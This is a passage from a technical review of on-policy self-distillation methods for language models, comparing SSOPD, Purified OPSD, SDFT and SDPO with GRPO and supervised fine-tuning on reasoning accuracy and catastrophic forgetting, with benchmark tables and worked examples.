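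As in SDPO, the model's own correct attempts can replace a reference solution. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* does this within GRPO, using a method called SSOPD. For each group of attempts, SSOPD puts the shortest correct one in the teacher's prompt, and the teacher supervises the opening of the longest wrong one. This loss is added to GRPO's with a weight proportional to $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of correct attempts, so the supervision is strongest when half the attempts succeed.

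| Qwen3 model | GRPO | SSOPD | OPSD with a reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.7% | 38.3% | 43.4% |
| 4 billion | 62.7% | 63.0% | 63.6% |
| 8 billion | 64.0% | 65.6% | 64.8% |

The two smaller models did better with the reference solution and the largest did better with its own attempts, though only the five-point gap at 1.7 billion parameters is clearly larger than chance would produce. A weak model has fewer correct attempts to learn from, and they may be less reliable, which would make an outside solution more valuable. But the methods differ in more than the source of the solution, because SSOPD also trains on GRPO's reward. The GRPO and OPSD figures are also identical to Zhao and colleagues' peak scores, which overstate accuracy.

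A different approach is to remove the parts of the teacher's signal that only reflect the text of the solution. Shen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Purified OPSD*, run the frozen initial model over the student's rollout three times. It sees the problem and the solution in one pass, only the solution in another, and only the problem in the third. If the three sets of probabilities are $q$, $r$ and $\pi_0$, the target is

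$$p(v)\;\propto\;\pi_0(v)\left(\frac{q(v)}{r(v)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is normally 1. In practice, they centre the logarithm of $q/r$ around zero and limit it to between −10 and 10. The extra passes add less than 10% to training time.

Suppose the solution to 17 × 6 begins with "10", and the model assigns "10" a probability of 0.95 whether it is given both the problem and the solution or only the solution. The ratio $q/r$ is then 1, so the solution's arbitrary opening doesn't affect the target, which keeps the initial model's relative probabilities of "10" and "7".

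The same division can remove a useful correction. After "7 × 6 =", a model given only the solution can copy the 42 from it, so $r$ is almost as high as $q$ for 42. The target then barely corrects a student that assigns a higher probability to 48.

Even so, Purified OPSD has worked well for models that reason at length, which ordinary OPSD tends to harm, as Kaur and colleagues also found. Shen, Tong and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, an OLMo model and a distilled DeepSeek model on each of two datasets. Averaged over three competitions, models trained with Purified OPSD scored 1.5 to 4.2 points higher than the original model in all eight cases, while those trained with ordinary OPSD ranged from 2.3 points lower to 0.5 higher. These scores come from the best of several checkpoints, which favours the trained models.

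Qiu and Agarwal repeated the comparison without choosing checkpoints. After 100 updates in thinking mode, Qwen3 models trained with Purified OPSD scored 0.7 to 1.9 points higher than the untrained models, and those trained with ordinary OPSD scored 1.9 to 3.6 points lower. With OLMo, they used the same loss for both targets. The model scored 55.8% before training, 58.5% with the purified target and 52.4% with the ordinary one. On two programming benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 4.5 and 6.6 points higher with Purified OPSD than with ordinary OPSD.

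They regard this as evidence that targets based on a solution can improve accuracy, since a teacher without a solution gives no update when the modes match. But the update disappears only under the ordinary loss. Without a solution, Purified OPSD's $q$ would equal $\pi_0$, and $r$ would come from a model that had seen neither the problem nor the solution. With $\beta=1$, the target would be proportional to $\pi_0^2/r$, which still differs from the student's predictions and favours tokens that the problem makes more likely. The right control would be to train on this target. Until someone does, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the solution.

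### How far the results reach

Most of these experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and trained a small set of added weights on maths problems for 100 to 300 updates. Accuracy also declined when Qiu and Agarwal trained all of a model's weights, so the added weights alone don't explain why ordinary OPSD deteriorates. But three sizes from one model family are too few to predict how much a much larger model would gain from a solution. Reasoning arbitrage also requires a model that can switch its thinking mode on and off, so the experiments with matching modes are more relevant to a model with only one mode.

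Information other than a worked solution may be more useful. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares 16 kinds of teacher prompt across three agent benchmarks and three student models. A correct solution alone was not enough, but observations from the environment, strategies that addressed the student's mistakes and detailed records of a successful run often improved learning. These improvements were less consistent for models that reason at length.

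In those agent tasks, information generally helped more when it changed the probabilities of the student's own tokens more, and when the changes were concentrated at known errors. In Qiu and Agarwal's maths experiments, the size of the change was a poor predictor of the gains. The solution raised the teacher's forward KL nearly twice as much on rollouts written in thinking mode as on those written with thinking off, but training on the thinking-off rollouts produced the largest gains.

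## Does training on its own rollouts keep a model from losing what it could do?

Training a model on a new task can make it worse at things it could already do, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. This problem is separate from exposure bias because it concerns how far training moves the model from its starting point, not the states the model encounters in use. For example, a model could learn to recover from its arithmetic mistakes and still lose some of its ability to follow instructions.

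Training on the model's own rollouts might limit forgetting. A rollout contains only text to which the model already assigns some probability, so updates mostly adjust existing behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning can train the model on text it would almost never write. The main evidence comes from reinforcement learning.

### RL's Razor

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on four new tasks. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot model was trained to pick up a can. The reward in reinforcement learning depended only on success or failure, with no penalty for moving away from the initial model. The researchers tested the language models' older abilities on six benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

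A method that learns little will usually forget little, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and retaining older abilities. As performance on the new task improved, scores on older tasks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most sharply when the new task was maths.

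They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under any training method. The best predictor was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial model, $\pi$ is the trained model and $x$ is a prompt from the *new* task. This is forward KL with the initial model as the target, and measuring it requires no data from the older tasks.

Because testing this on language models takes a lot of compute, they also ran hundreds of small experiments on image classification. A small network first learned to classify clothing and handwritten digits, then continued training on the digits alone. Any label of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label a picture of a 6 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. A curve based on the KL explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained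 at most 58%. In the language model experiments, the KL explained 71%.

The digit task has many perfect solutions at very different distances from the initial network. Suppose the initial network gives each even label a probability of 0.18 and each odd label 0.02 for a picture of a 6. A perfect network could give each even label 0.2, or it could always answer 0. The distance from the initial network, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, is ln(0.2/0.18), or about 0.11, for the first solution and ln(1/0.18), or about 1.71, for the second. SFT on data that labels every even digit 0 leads to the second. Reinforcement learning rewards all five even labels equally, so the reward does not push the network to drop the other four.

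*RL's Razor* is the hypothesis that, among the policies that solve a task, on-policy reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the initial model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove this for a success-or-failure reward, but their proof makes assumptions about the set of possible policies, and neural networks do not generally satisfy them. The proof also uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, while the best predictor of forgetting was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$.

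SFT can cause even less forgetting than reinforcement learning if its labels are close enough to the initial model's predictions. The researchers showed this on the digit task by calculating which always-correct labels were closest to those predictions. By this account, training on rollouts isn't enough to prevent forgetting if the targets move the model far from where it started.

### Self-distillation from demonstrations

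*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether self-distillation has the same advantage when there is no reward. In its method, *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning* (SDFT), the teacher sees the student's prompt, an expert's response to it, and an instruction to write its own response. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, and training otherwise works as in OPSD.

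The demonstration improved the teacher without changing it very much. On tool use, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 42% of the problems alone and 100% with a demonstration. The KL divergence between the model with a demonstration and the initial model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained on the demonstrations with SFT.

The table shows the results of training the model on one task at a time. Before training, the model averaged 65.5% on the older abilities.

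| New task | Before training | SFT | SDFT | Older abilities after SFT | Older abilities after SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 32.1% | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 30.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

SDFT learned more and forgot less on every task, but it still caused some losses that its averages don't show. Training on science lowered the model's instruction-following score from 74.3% to 66.8% with SDFT, and to 35.3% with SFT.

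They also trained one model on the three tasks in turn. With SDFT, it kept each skill while it learned the next, but with SFT, its performance on each task dropped once training moved to another. The experiment did not include reinforcement learning. SDFT and SFT also differed in both the states and the targets used for training, so the comparison does not show how much the student's own rollouts contributed.

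### The opposite result

*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared SDPO with GRPO by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 thinking model on maths, science, tool use and coding, in that order. Each task got 50 updates, except coding, which got 20. SDPO's teacher had a successful attempt by the student in its context. The table gives the model's average accuracy on ten benchmarks covering the four tasks, logic and general knowledge.

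| Stage | GRPO | SDPO, frozen teacher | SDPO, teacher moving 5% per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.6% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| After maths | 64.5% | 64.3% | 60.6% |
| After science | 66.9% | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| After tool use | 69.1% | 59.0% | under 0.1% |
| After coding | 69.9% | 52.6% | under 0.1% |

SDPO with a frozen teacher kept up with GRPO for two tasks and then fell far behind. With the faster-moving teacher, it collapsed completely. The main SDPO runs computed the loss only on the text after the model's reasoning. Including the reasoning lowered the frozen-teacher result from 52.6% to 42.8%.

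Hübotter and colleagues, who developed SDPO, had found the opposite order. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on LiveCodeBench, then tested it on instruction following, open-ended requests and general knowledge. Its average score fell from 43.5% to 42.4% with SDPO, 41.8% with GRPO and 41.4% with SFT on programs written by the teacher. SDPO also improved programming the most. The differences are small, and the safest conclusion is that none of the three methods made the model lose much of its general ability.

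### Which differences could explain the conflict?

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues | Hübotter and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in a row | one or three | one | one to four |
| Length of training | one or two passes through each dataset | about 80 updates | 50 updates per task, 20 for coding |
| Teacher's prompt includes | expert's demonstration | program output, student's successful attempts | student's successful attempts |
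| Teacher's weights | moving 1% to 5% per update | nearly frozen or moving slowly | frozen or moving 5% per update in the sequence |
| Compared with | SFT | SFT and GRPO | GRPO, and SFT for one model |

The number of tasks explains much of the conflict, since the two papers do not disagree when the model is trained on coding alone. Wang and colleagues also trained their thinking model this way, the closest match to Hübotter and colleagues' experiment. Its average on the eight benchmarks outside coding rose from 64.1% to 67.2% with a frozen SDPO teacher and to 64.4% with GRPO. Most of SDPO's lead came from the two maths benchmarks, and without them the methods were within half a point of each other.

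The result of training on a single task depends on the task. Training on maths lowered the average on the other subjects by 0.9 points with SDPO and raised it by 1.7 with GRPO. The largest losses under SDPO tended to be on benchmarks moderately similar to the training task. For example, accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell whichever of the four tasks the model trained on. Wang and colleagues suggest that such benchmarks are similar enough to the training task to be affected by the training, but not similar enough to benefit from it.

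The later decline was partly a failure to learn rather than forgetting. Training the original model on tool use with a frozen SDPO teacher raised its tool-use score from 48.9% to 55.5%. After the model had trained on maths and science, the same training lowered the score from 48.5% to 37.4%. Wang and colleagues' experiments do not show why the model had become worse at learning this task.

The teacher's update rate could explain the complete collapse, which happened only with the teacher that moved 5% per update. After 50 updates, the initial weights make up 8% of such a teacher's average, compared with 61% at a rate of 1%. Wang and colleagues did not test the slower rate in their sequence. But the frozen teacher's student also declined, so the teacher's movement can't be the whole explanation.

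The size of the updates could also explain part of SDPO's greater forgetting relative to GRPO. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high for SDPO as for GRPO, and four times as many problems per update. They took the learning rates from Hübotter and colleagues, so update size probably does not explain why the two papers disagree.

One of Wang and colleagues' tests supports this. They took the maths-trained SDPO model and kept only half of the change in its weights, restricted to the 16 largest components in each weight matrix. Its score on other subjects then fell by only 0.1 points, instead of 0.9. It still scored 50.2% on AIME, above GRPO's 44.7%. A form of SDPO that changes the weights less might therefore learn more than GRPO without forgetting much, though GRPO still did better on the other subjects.

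The scores also mix lost ability with changes in how the model writes its answers. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Qwen3 model without a thinking mode. After SDPO training on maths, its score on a four-option test of general knowledge fell from 56.8% to 3.0%. Guessing would earn about 25%, so the model must often have failed to give an answer the scoring program could read. GRPO training on science raised the score on the same test from 57.6% to 86.5%, which is too much to attribute to new knowledge. But SDPO also lowered this model's AIME score from 50.0% to 35.8% after training only on maths, so the number of tasks can't explain that drop.

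### Does self-distillation move the model further than necessary?

Wang and colleagues explain their results with an argument based on RL's Razor. For a given success rate, the policy closest to the initial model keeps the relative probabilities of all the correct rollouts, and of all the wrong ones. Let $Q$ be this policy's distribution over whole rollouts, $P_0$ the initial model's, and $P$ that of a student that matches its SDPO teacher and has the same success rate as $Q$. Then

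$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_0)=\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\ge 0$$

The model in the earlier example starts 17 × 6 with "10" in 80% of attempts and "7" in the rest, and both openings succeed equally often. If the teacher raises the share of "10" to 95%, the student moves about 0.09 nats further from the initial model without becoming more accurate.

However, the identity holds for any policy with the same success rate, including one trained with GRPO, so it shows that self-distillation can cause unnecessary drift, but not that it causes more than GRPO does. For the comparison with GRPO, Wang and colleagues rely on measurements of the weights and of embeddings of the model's responses, both of which changed more under SDPO. But changes in the weights predicted forgetting poorly in the digit experiments, and SDPO's higher learning rate could have caused larger changes by itself.

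One way to limit the drift is to move the student only part of the way to the teacher. *iSDFT* (2026) sets how much of the teacher's information the student's target carries. It describes ordinary SDFT as the extreme case, in which the target is the teacher's full prediction.

### How a moving teacher can amplify a habit

When the SDPO model with the faster-moving teacher collapsed, it endlessly repeated "\boxed", a formatting command. The maths and science prompts require the final answer inside this command, but the tool-use prompts require a different format. Wang and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which the student writes the command too often, the teacher starts to favour it too because its weights follow the student's, and the teacher's predictions then reinforce the student's overuse.

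Suppose that seeing a solution with a boxed answer doubles the teacher's odds of writing "\boxed" where it doesn't belong. If the student starts with a probability of 1%, the teacher's is about 2%. A frozen teacher stays at about 2%, and so does a student that matches it. If the teacher instead copies the student's weights after each round, the odds double each round, and after seven rounds the student writes "\boxed" in such places more than half the time.

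The divergence between student and teacher fell sharply as the model collapsed, which fits this account, because both were assigning similar probabilities to useless text. Training can therefore be going badly even when the loss is low. In a separate experiment on maths, Wang and colleagues replaced the continuously moving teacher with one that they updated only every ten steps. The teacher moved about as far in total, but average accuracy on five benchmarks was 71.8% instead of 65.3%, so continuous movement seems to cause much of the damage.

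Attempts to stop the collapse only partly succeeded. Randomly leaving 75% of tokens out of the loss raised the average after three tasks from almost zero to 23.5%. Making coding the third task instead of tool use preserved most of the model's coding and science ability, but its tool-use score still fell below 1%.

SDFT students also pick up habits from the teacher's prompt. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found that some began their answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." even though they were given no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss largely removed the habit. The demonstrations in SDFT stay the same throughout training, but the teacher's prompt in SDPO contains the student's own successful attempts, so a habit could return to the teacher through the prompt even if the teacher's weights are frozen. This might contribute to the decline with a frozen teacher,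 but Wang and colleagues did not test it.

### How the four methods rank

The best-supported conclusion is that ordinary SFT on someone else's solutions makes a model forget more than GRPO does. The RL's Razor experiments support this, as do those of Wang and colleagues, who trained their non-thinking model on maths, science and tool use in turn. Its average score rose from 51.6% to 71.8% with GRPO but fell to 0% with SFT and to 11.6% with SDPO using a frozen teacher.

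Standard reinforcement learning can also cause severe forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* when they trained models that take both images and text on a varied series of reasoning tasks. They argue that earlier tests used tasks that were outdated or too similar.

Self-distillation usually causes less forgetting than SFT, but it is not settled whether it causes more or less than GRPO. A fair comparison would train models with self-distillation and GRPO under many different settings, as in the RL's Razor experiments, and compare forgetting between models that perform equally well on the new tasks.

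For on-policy distillation from a separate teacher, forgetting depends on what the teacher has retained, though in Nie's small experiment the student kept more of its earlier abilities than the damaged teacher did. The initial model can also serve as the teacher to undo earlier forgetting. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tried this after SFT on science questions, using general-purpose prompts. The average score on older abilities rose from 53.4% to 60.2%, and the science score stayed at 66%.
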